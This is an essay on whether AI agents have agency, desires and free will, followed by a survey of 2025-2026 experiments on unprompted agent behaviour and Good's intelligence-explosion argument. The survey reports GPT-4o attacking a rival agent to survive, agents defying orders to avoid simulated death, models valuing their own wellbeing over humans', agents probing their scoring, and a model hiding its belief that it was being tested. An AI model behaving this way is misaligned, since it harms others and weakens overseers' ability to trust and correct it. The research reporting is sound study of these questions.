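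### Learned control by internal states

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, wanted an agent's own history to explain why it acts as it does. On his theory, as Butlin sets it out, an output is an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. The system has an internal state that varies with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce that output when it is in that state.
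3. It learns this partly because the state varies with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good and learns to eat them. Its visual system already entered a certain state whenever a red pellet came into view, so linking that state to pecking was worth learning. The state now works rather like a belief that a red pellet is ahead, and it makes the bird peck.

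Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches on the heating. An engineer set up that connection, so the thermostat fails a test that requires an agent to have learned such connections itself. *E. coli* would fail too, because evolution connected its receptors to its motors.

Dennett asked why learning should count for more than evolution or design, and the question is fair because all three could produce exactly the same connection. Butlin accepts, for the sake of argument, Dretske's view that learning counts for more, and suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew.

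His own objection is that the theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it developed internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, it came to output "panda" when those patterns occur. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, as a heart does, and we don't think of a heart as an agent.

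### Sensitivity to instrumental value

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program from DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. AlexNet's answers have no effect on the next picture, whereas DQN's moves change what appears on the screen next, and it learns by Q-learning which moves pay off later. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

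1. It responds selectively to its inputs, and learning is part of the reason why.
2. The process that made it respond this way was sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influenced the process, and the process worked to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as the total score in a game.

DQN meets both. It would still be an agent if its developers switched off learning after training, because its training would still explain its moves.

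Butlin's emphasis on history has the strange consequence that two programs can behave identically though only one is an agent. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation, then use AlexNet's training method to teach another network to give the same outputs. The copy plays exactly as DQN does, but Butlin says it isn't an agent, because its training took no account of what each move led to. Dennett's test can't distinguish the two programs. Butlin's distinction may be right about why the moves occur, but the difference wouldn't matter to an opponent.

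A language model first learns to imitate people by predicting the next word in existing text, and during this training its predictions do not affect what it reads next. In 2022 Butlin concluded that models trained only in this way are not agents, however well they write about plans. Since then, developers have also used reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program and running its tests. In these tasks, each action changes what the model reads next, and the reward may depend on the final result. A language-model agent of 2026 with this training meets Butlin's conditions much more clearly.

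Some reinforcement learners, such as R-Max, go further by using a model of their surroundings to search ahead. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, says that these systems can reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung thinks they show only goal-directed control, the kind that the devaluation experiments found in rats. He proposes that a system would act for reasons in the fuller sense if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether something less sophisticated would also be enough.

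### Whether language-model agents have desires

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents. Each agent had a written record of its observations, memories and goals, and used a language model every night to plan the next day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

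Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that agents like these plausibly have beliefs and desires. They didn't choose one theory of desire and defend it, but went through the leading theories to find out what each implied:

- Jerry Fodor required internal states that have a meaning, cause behaviour and mostly follow the patterns of everyday psychology. A sentence in the agent's file about wanting a party has a meaning, and it leads the agent to send invitations, much as a person's wish for a party would.
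- Robert Stalnaker held, roughly, that you desire something if you tend to do whatever would help to achieve it, supposing your beliefs were correct. The agent's behaviour fits this too.
- Dennett and Donald Davidson required behaviour that makes sense in the light of the beliefs and desires we ascribe, and inviting people is a sensible thing to do if you want a party.

On other theories, these agents may lack desires. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to come about, an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Psychofunctionalists think that scientific psychology, not common sense, should determine what role a desire plays. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) allows that they could also deny that these agents have desires, because the agents are built very differently from people.

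Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition to exclude marionettes and characters in novels. According to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the dispute, something has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about what it should do explain everything it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language-model agents pass because no designer had a view about each particular output.

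The puppeteer might also be the language model itself. If the model works out what a party-loving character would do next, as a novelist might, the character looks like the model's puppet. But this objection works only if the model has beliefs and desires, in which case something in the machine has them anyway.

Butlin replied in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2024), which the Sorbonne slides summarise. He accepted that the Smallville agents are agents. By then his criterion was whether a system's sensitivity to instrumental value could explain its outputs, and he applied it to language models with different additions:

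- A chatbot with no further training is a borderline case. It depends on how systematically the chatbot can learn from the text in front of it.
- A chatbot trained by reinforcement on people's ratings is an agent, although its training may reward single replies and not whole conversations.
- The Smallville agents qualify because their memories and lists of goals let them learn which actions are useful.
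- Reflexion, a system that reviews its failed attempts and uses the lessons in the next one, is the clearest case.

Butlin and his opponents agree that these systems are agents with goals, but Butlin denies that having a goal is enough for having a desire.

### Radioman

Butlin's main example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who in 1993 imagined being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio that he sees is off. He isn't hoping for music or news, he doesn't dislike silence, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. If the switch were out of reach, he would presumably fetch a chair to reach it.

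Radioman, as philosophers call him, meets Stalnaker's definition of desire because he reliably acts to turn radios on. Yet he seems to have no reason to do so, and it would be odd to think that his life goes better with every radio he turns on. Butlin concludes that a desire must do more than combine with beliefs to cause action, and he suggests two further requirements.

The first requirement concerns practical reasoning. The process that selects actions must be one that succeeds when the actions serve the agent's goals and fails when they don't. A model trained only to predict text may not work like this. If its prompt says that an incompetent burglar wants to open a safe, the most accurate continuation is probably a bad plan. A model reasoning practically on the burglar's behalf would look for a good one. Reinforcement learning on completed tasks rewards good plans, so a recent agent is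 more likely to meet this requirement than the agents in Smallville were.

Butlin also requires that desires come from a process that tends to fit them together. In people, desires share sources of reward, frustration encourages us to drop aims that conflict, and we sometimes approve of a desire or try to suppress it. Rats do some of this through incentive learning. Butlin thinks the Smallville agents fail this test because designers wrote their goals and the agents reflect only on their memories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, say that these agents' goals can change over time and that an agent's reflection includes conclusions about its values.

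Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to the Radioman case by treating it as one of compulsion. They suggest that a genuine attraction works through reasoning about how to achieve the agent's aims as a whole. The party-planning agent reasons this way, so on their account it is not like Radioman.

Radioman is good evidence that a bare disposition to act is not a desire, but weaker evidence for Butlin's particular requirements, because he might simply lack the thought that there is something good about a working radio. An addict's craving also fits badly with the addict's other aims, but it is clearly a desire. Butlin could reply that the addict's desires mostly do fit together. That is reasonable, but it turns a requirement on each desire into a requirement on the whole agent, which a language-model agent with many trained preferences might come closer to meeting.

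### List's three conditions for free will

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, thinks some machines could have free will as well as desires. He starts from the ordinary distinction between someone who commits a planned crime and someone who does damage while sleepwalking, and proposes three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient:

- **Intentional agency:** it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
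- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and similar states are what make the difference to its actions.

Suppose an agent buys a cinema ticket because its goal is to see a film. By List's definition, the goal "makes the difference" because the agent would not have bought the ticket without it, and would still have bought one if it had had the same goal in slightly different circumstances. The exact pattern of numbers inside the computer explains the purchase less well, because many slightly different patterns would have led to the same purchase.

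The alternatives are harder to find in a computer whose every step follows from the one before. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The full state of the hardware may allow only one next step. But many hardware states fit the description "wants to see a film and knows of two cinemas", and some lead to one cinema and some to the other, so both are open at the level of beliefs and goals. He adds that a choice can be free and still predictable. For example, his friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he could order a beer.

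List doesn't want to ascribe free will to thermostats or chess computers, so he ascribes it only where treating a system as a choosing agent explains clearly more than the alternatives do. He says a chess computer can also be described as a rule that turns each position on the board into the next one. This is the weakest part of his account, because the rule is "make the move that scores highest", and List admits in a footnote that this may just be another way of describing a choice. His standard also depends on how complicated a system is. If it is impracticable to explain an AI system without referring to goals, he thinks the case for its free will is as good as the case for human free will.

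He does not think free will requires consciousness or constant initiative. A system that waits for a prompt could have free will while it is working and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal.

In 2025 the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied List's three conditions to "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone, and Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4 that explores the video game Minecraft, sets itself tasks and stores the skills it learns. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela found that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that we can understand and predict them only by assuming they have free will. He calls this functional free will, to distinguish it from a physical kind in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. List rejects the distinction because he thinks free will exists only at the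 level of agents.

Voyager is a more useful example than Martela's imaginary drone, because he could give the drone whatever abilities he liked. Voyager chooses between tasks, but its designers gave it the final goal of discovering as much as possible and becoming the best Minecraft player in the world. It cannot choose a different one. An agent can have free will in List's sense without having any say over its final goals.

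*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, mainly objects that List has merged free will with functional autonomy, which is roughly what operational autonomy means here. It proposes three levels. A system with functional autonomy pursues fixed ends flexibly. One with strong free will can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values. The third level, moral responsibility, also requires sensitivity to norms and reasons. The paper places all current AI systems on the lowest level and warns that placing them higher could let developers avoid blame by claiming that the system made the decision.

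Some of the criticism does not apply to List. The article says that he treats beliefs and goals as mere summaries without causal power, but his third condition requires them to be causes. List also says explicitly that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, so the warning about blame applies better to Martela, who said that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent.

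The article is right that List's conditions don't require the ability to revise one's goals. Its claim that this ability needs consciousness and emotions such as guilt is less well supported. The claim relies partly on experiments in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. Those experiments are evidence about how people use the term "free will", not about what a machine would need to change its goals.

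### Frankfurt's second-order volitions

Frankfurt's 1971 paper sets a different standard, because it concerns an agent's attitude to its own desires. He used "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and built up his account from there:

1. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug.
2. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire.
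3. A second-order volition is a desire that a certain desire should be one's will.

Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug in order to understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but it isn't a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. An unwilling addict has a second-order volition, because he wants to be moved by his desire to stay off the drug. For Frankfurt, this makes the addict a person, but his will isn't free, because the craving moves him anyway. Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a wanton.

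An agent can pass the test wherever its desires came from. Engineers could in principle give a machine a second-order volition, just as parents try to give their children one by teaching them not to act in anger. It is also not obvious why a second-order desire should count as the agent's own will. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and that someone could be a wanton about those too.

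To pass, a machine would have to represent the desire that moves it to act, prefer to be moved by a different one, and hold that preference for its own sake rather than just as a means to finishing a task. A filter that blocks illegal actions would not be enough, because it acts on behaviour and not on a desire. A language-model agent might write that it would rather be honest than flatter its user, and then flatter the user. A reader could not tell from its words whether it is like the unwilling addict or is a wanton that has learned to write as an unwilling addict would.

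### The four cases compared

The tests don't fall into a simple order from least to most demanding. DQN's copy passes Dretske's test but fails Butlin's test of agency, and a machine might meet List's conditions without meeting Butlin's requirements for desire.

| Test | Thermostat | Game-playing reinforcement learner | Language-model agent of 2026 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
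| Learned control by internal states | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity to instrumental value | No | Yes | Yes, if trained on tasks with many steps or able to learn from its own attempts | Yes |
| Desire, on most leading theories | No, or barely | Doubtful, as it may not represent the outcomes it brings about | Plausibly | Yes |
| Desire, with practical reasoning and a process that fits desires together | No | No | Uncertain on reasoning, doubtful on fit | Yes |
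| Free will by the three conditions | No | Probably not, if a rule for the next move explains it as well | Arguably, while it is working | Yes |
| Revising final goals in the light of values | No | No | No good evidence | Yes |
| Second-order volition | No | No | No good evidence | Usually |

The game-player is DQN or a similar system that stores the value of actions. A learner that used a model of its surroundings to search ahead would do better on the two rows about desire.

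### Facts inside the model and lines between concepts

Some of the uncertainty about language-model agents concerns what happens inside them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separate two such questions. One is whether language models have internal representations of the world, and they think the evidence for this is strong. In one experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

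The model was tracking the board, but it was trained to predict the next move, not to win. That leaves the other question, whether language models have stable dispositions to act that a goal would explain. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Vaid's results give some reason for doubt, since the same model hardly ever cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing a cheat accepted. People also follow bad examples, though, so a disposition that changes with what others do may still be real. According to HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, Goldstein is unsure whether today's AI has beliefs and desires of its own.

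Butlin's question about practical reasoning is also factual. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents the goal, change it, and check whether the model's plans change to match. They could test an agent's professed second-order volitions in a similar way, by checking whether what it writes about its motives matches what causes its behavior, and whether the preference it reports has any effect. It is even easier to check whether the Smallville agents' goals change through reflection, because the goals are sentences in a file.

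Other disagreements would remain even if we knew everything about the machine. Butlin and Dennett could inspect every number in DQN and its copy and still disagree about whether the copy is an agent, because they disagree about whether its history matters. Butlin could agree with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on how an agent acquired each of its goals and still disagree with them about whether a desire must have a particular kind of origin. List and his critics in Tehran already agree on the main facts about a system like Voyager, which chooses its tasks but not its final goal. They disagree about whether to call that free will.

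Whether a language-model agent is conscious, in the sense of feeling anything, is a question of fact, but philosophers and scientists do not agree on what to look for inside the model. If it feels nothing, whether it can still have a desire depends largely on how we define desire.

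## What present AI systems do unprompted

Since 2025, a few researchers have left AI agents alone to see what they do. Others have asked language models to choose between hundreds of outcomes, or put them in simulated worlds where they could starve.

### Acting unasked and choosing a purpose

The personal agents that companies sell in 2026 can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for an instruction each time. An owner might ask an agent to look after their travel, and it might then rebook a cancelled train while they are asleep. The agent would be choosing that action itself, but for a purpose its owner gave it.

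*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work once its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In one overnight session, it picked its own tasks and corrected its own mistakes. It looked for things to fix because its designers had built in routines for patrolling the computer and improving itself. They had also set a policy that ruled out publishing, paying for anything or making destructive changes.

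An agent that writes its own goals may still be following instructions. The program in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) includes a stage where the model has to set itself a task. Agents in the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026) usually receive a message saying that they have no set goal and may choose their own, but the message also suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing or fighting. An agent that goes exploring after reading this may just be picking from the list. The researchers also tested a version without the message, which is a better test of initiative.

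According to Chai and Railton, agency does not require end goals to come from outside the agent, though people still set most of them for AI systems. So to find an agent that chose its own purpose, we need to find an end goal that came from neither its instructions nor its design.

### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, looked for patterns in how agents behave when they have no assigned task. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Whenever an agent finished a response, the program restarted it with its last note as the input. Szeider tested six models from four companies, running each model three times for ten cycles per run.

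One of the agents that set themselves projects chose to study ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have borrowed the idea to find short paths through networks. The agent proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced through the code step by step and found four bugs. Another agent, built on Google's Gemini, tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes.

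No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is evidence against the idea that any capable agent will seek resources and survival as means to its goals, but it is weak evidence because few of these projects needed either.

The experiment shows that an agent can keep a project going for ten cycles without supervision. It is weaker evidence of initiative, because the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. Three runs per model is also a small sample. Szeider kept the randomness of the models' output low, which probably made runs of the same model more alike, but the agent built on xAI's Grok still behaved differently in each of its three runs.

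Szeider also had every model read all 18 records and rate how much conscious experience the agent had, on a scale from 1 to 10. The same record could get ratings from 1 to 9, depending on the model. A model's statements about an agent's inner life, including its own, are therefore poor evidence of what that inner life is like.

In a much larger experiment, agents received less encouragement, and most did very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of records from four invented public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. Each folder contained unfinished work, including pending decisions. The agents could read and write files for up to 50 turns. In 1,800 runs, the instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want."

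The agents opened the records in 97% of these runs, but in 80% they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. They produced something, or at least set themselves a task, in 19% of runs. When told to write a short summary, they produced something in 86% of runs, so most of the agents could use the tools.

In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the experiment recorded a sensible request as inaction. The agents also worked in folders where nothing changed unless they changed it, so agents that respond to events would look less active there than in an office.

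Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. In Szeider's experiment, it spent all three runs investigating its own nature or thinking. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it produced a file or a task of its own in 32% of runs, typically by reading each file once, writing one summary and stopping. The two studies measure different things, since pages of reflection would not count as output in the second, but the comparison still suggests that some of the initiative Szeider's agents showed came from his prompt.

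Most of the ten models in the larger study were small or old by late 2026, and stronger ones may behave differently. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one unfinished task in 87% of its runs, while the other nine models did so in 3% of theirs. This shows that a model can need much less direction than its predecessors did, but not that Sonnet 4.5 has more initiative, because the instruction asked for work.

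Agents may also need more time. In *OpenLife*, Masumori and colleagues kept six agents running on the chat service Discord and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages eventually outnumbered replies, but they increased most steeply after the researchers changed how they framed the agents' situation. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of that change from anything that emerged by itself. The agents also had to pay their running costs from a starting balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Earning money is hard even for an agent with good reason to try, so we can't tell from this failure whether the agents cared about surviving.

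### Whether a model's preferences fit together

An agent that sits idle might still prefer some outcomes to others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for such preferences in *Utility Engineering* by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

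They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random in each of the three comparisons, two of the eight equally likely patterns of answers would be cycles, so cycles would occur 25% of the time. In the largest models, they occurred less than 1% of the time.

Next, the researchers tried to summarise all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a score, called its utility. Since answers vary, each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The chance that a model picks x over y is then:

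P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should pick each option half the time. A single set of scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

This is good evidence of consistency, but consistent answers don't require wants. A model that knows some geography could pick the larger city in thousands of pairs with hardly any cycles, and this would not mean it wanted cities to be large. A model that has learned which outcomes people usually call good could rank parrots and property rights just as consistently without wanting either.

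Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking questions with no listed options, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. The scores therefore apply beyond the original format, but the models only stated a choice, and nobody checked whether they would give anything up to save the painting.

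Some preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which fits the prediction that a machine would try to keep its final goals. But the researchers say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models were, however, more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

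### Survival in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied how models behaved in a simulation where they could die. The agents lived on a grid of 900 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and finding food restored 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The researchers explained these rules to the agents and listed the possible actions, but did not tell them to survive.

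In the harshest test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. The researchers then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (no mention of a game) |
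|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the spread of the results also fits six trials per model and condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five without the extra sentence and in one with it. If the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks in twelve trials would still be split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

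Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they mostly stopped when the model was told it was only playing a game. But the model could also have been continuing a story. "If your energy drops below zero, you die" could open a story about desperate survivors, and people expect different behaviour from a character in a game. Both versions were simulations, and the model could have inferred this from the list of coordinates and energy levels it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often in both versions, which is a slightly better sign of a stable disposition, but there were only three attacks in each set of six.

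In another test, agents were told to collect treasure to the north. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed poison that would soon kill them, they complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

The drop may reflect self-preservation overriding an order, or the agents may have refused to cross the poison because, like Russell's coffee robot, they couldn't complete their task if they died. In fact, the models that always complied got only about half as far north on the poisoned route as on the safe one. To separate the two motives, the experiment would need a version in which the agent died just after delivering the treasure.

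### Imitation, reward and lasting goals

Unasked-for aims have also appeared outside experiments designed to look for them. OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 pursued aims that nobody had given them, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

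Models may behave this way because they imitate human text. Masumori and Ikegami favour this explanation for their own results, since people's writing is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tend to have more similar preferences, and suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. Imitation would also explain why telling GPT-4o that it was in a game had such a large effect, and why an agent with nothing to do might write about the nature of its own mind. It explains the events of July less well, although models could also have learned about gaming exams from human writing.

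Unprompted behaviour can also be a by-product of reward. A model rewarded for finishing thousands of tasks may invent one when it has none, which is roughly how Szeider explains the projects that OpenAI's models started. We might also expect systems trained on scores to show an interest in the scorer. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses "want" for outward behaviour that can reasonably be seen as fulfilling aims acquired in training. He thinks it is basically certain that AI has wants in that sense.

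But reward doesn't always make agents more active. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in three simulated environments for 100 steps with no task, and counted how many of the important places, objects and situations they discovered. Open-source models explored little, and reinforcement learning on tasks could make exploration worse. Training that rewards following instructions might also explain why so many of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents said they needed an instruction. If reward can explain both activity and idleness, it doesn't explain much about a particular model until we know what that model was rewarded for.

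The third possibility is that some models have goals that persist across settings. This is compatible with the other two, which are about where a behaviour came from. Agents can keep pursuing a goal after it stops helping them earn reward, as Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agents did, and a goal learned by imitating people could persist in the same way. Whether a goal persists matters more for predicting what a machine will do next than where the goal came from.

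There is some evidence that models have lasting dispositions. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with runs by the same models in a nearly empty folder, and the most productive models in one setting were mostly the most productive in the other. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. But a tendency to produce files is not a goal. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured are closer to goals, though the models stated them rather than acted on them. There is also evidence against lasting dispositions, since a single sentence may have been enough to change GPT-4o from usually attacking to usually not attacking.

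Imitation and encouraging prompts seem enough to explain most of what agents did in the no-task and survival experiments. Reward is the more likely explanation for the events of July. None of these studies shows a model pursuing a final goal of its own across settings, although they were not well designed to detect such a goal.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an agent keeps making secret copies of its notes while playing a fantasy game, filling in a spreadsheet and taking a maths test, even though it loses marks each time and nothing in the instructions mentions survival. The best explanation would be a goal that persists across settings, even if that goal began as imitation or as a by-product of earlier rewards. Imitation alone would be a poor explanation, because few texts about spreadsheets contain a character who does this. Reward in the present task would be no better,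 because the copying lowers that reward.

Researchers would learn more by changing the training. If two models differed only in that one was trained on stories about survival, and only that one attacked its neighbour, imitation would be the obvious cause. To test for effects of reward, researchers could compare copies of one model saved before and after each stage of reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of AI misbehaviour to check whether particular training runs reinforced it. Outsiders usually can't do this, because companies keep the saved copies and training records private.

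A test that needs fewer resources is to put an agent somewhere unfamiliar. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent called Eko, which operates in a world that did not exist when its model was trained. Nobody prompts Eko to set itself tasks, experiment or play, and the researchers watch whether it does so anyway. They also give it new goals and edit its written memory to see how earlier activity affects what it can do. The model cannot copy what people have written about this world, but it could still copy how people generally behave in new places.

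Editing an agent's memory helps show where its goals come from, because a goal may exist only as a note in a file. If the agent drops a project once someone deletes the note about it, the model itself probably had no lasting tendency to pursue it. If a fresh copy with an empty memory takes up the same project, the tendency must come from the model or its instructions.

### Looking inside the model

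Researchers can also look for a goal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes like those in the Othello experiment could predict a model's utilities from its activations, and did so better in larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that this information guides what the model does.

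*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into English. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards closer matches, so the descriptions have to carry information about the original activation. The Anthropic team used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

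That finding matters for every experiment in which researchers leave an agent alone and watch. An agent that recognises a test may do what it expects the testers want, or behave as agents in published tests did, and its written reasoning may not show this.

However, the translations may not be true or even understandable, because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. A description such as "the model wants to survive" would need the same checks, because the model might only have been processing a story about survival.

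*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly aimed to understand fully how models work, announced a shift in December 2026 towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team already uses tools that turn activations into text as a basis for monitoring Claude, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

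Neel Nanda, who works on the same problems at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using these methods to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). The same applies to goals of any kind. If researchers found an internal state that represented some outcome, and changing it changed the model's plans in a game, an office and a laboratory, that would be strong evidence of a lasting goal. If they found nothing, the model might have no such goal, or the goal might take a form that their tools can't yet detect.

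## How fast intelligence could grow once machines improve machines

An AI system can be good at AI research whether or not it has lasting goals of its own. Step 4 of the argument from evolution to superintelligence claims that once machines are good enough at this research, each improvement will bring the next one sooner. Economists have put the idea into an equation, and a few researchers have tried to measure the number that the result depends on.

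### Good's argument, premise by premise

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

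Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled the argument out. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. His premises were:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
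3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops capable designers from using their abilities.

The first premise requires only one success, which might come from copying a human brain in software or from artificial evolution. The second requires one further gain. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Brain copying doesn't qualify, since a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original, but engineers can extend machine learning by improving the algorithm or training for longer. Companies have already done this many times with the machine learning behind today's systems, so the second premise seems fairly well supported.

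The third premise depends on a long series of gains in intelligence. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some amount. Since it is also a better designer, it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much, and so on. This works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

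Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it. The 49th generation will be over 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain will stay below 22% however many generations follow. We can't tell from Good's argument which of these to expect, because it shows that a better designer could improve on its own design but not by how much.

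Chalmers defends the thesis by pointing out that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, but he designed a computer, which most people never do. This example is suggestive, but Turing worked in a field that almost nobody had explored. The same extra ability might achieve much less in a field where thousands of people had already found the easy ideas.

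The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear, and Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. He therefore offers a version that replaces intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself. Programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they depend on programming or that good programmers can build systems that have them.

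### What r decides

Economists already had an equation for how research produces progress. In a version that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves at the rate:

dA/dt = δE<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, E is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much adding researchers helps, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

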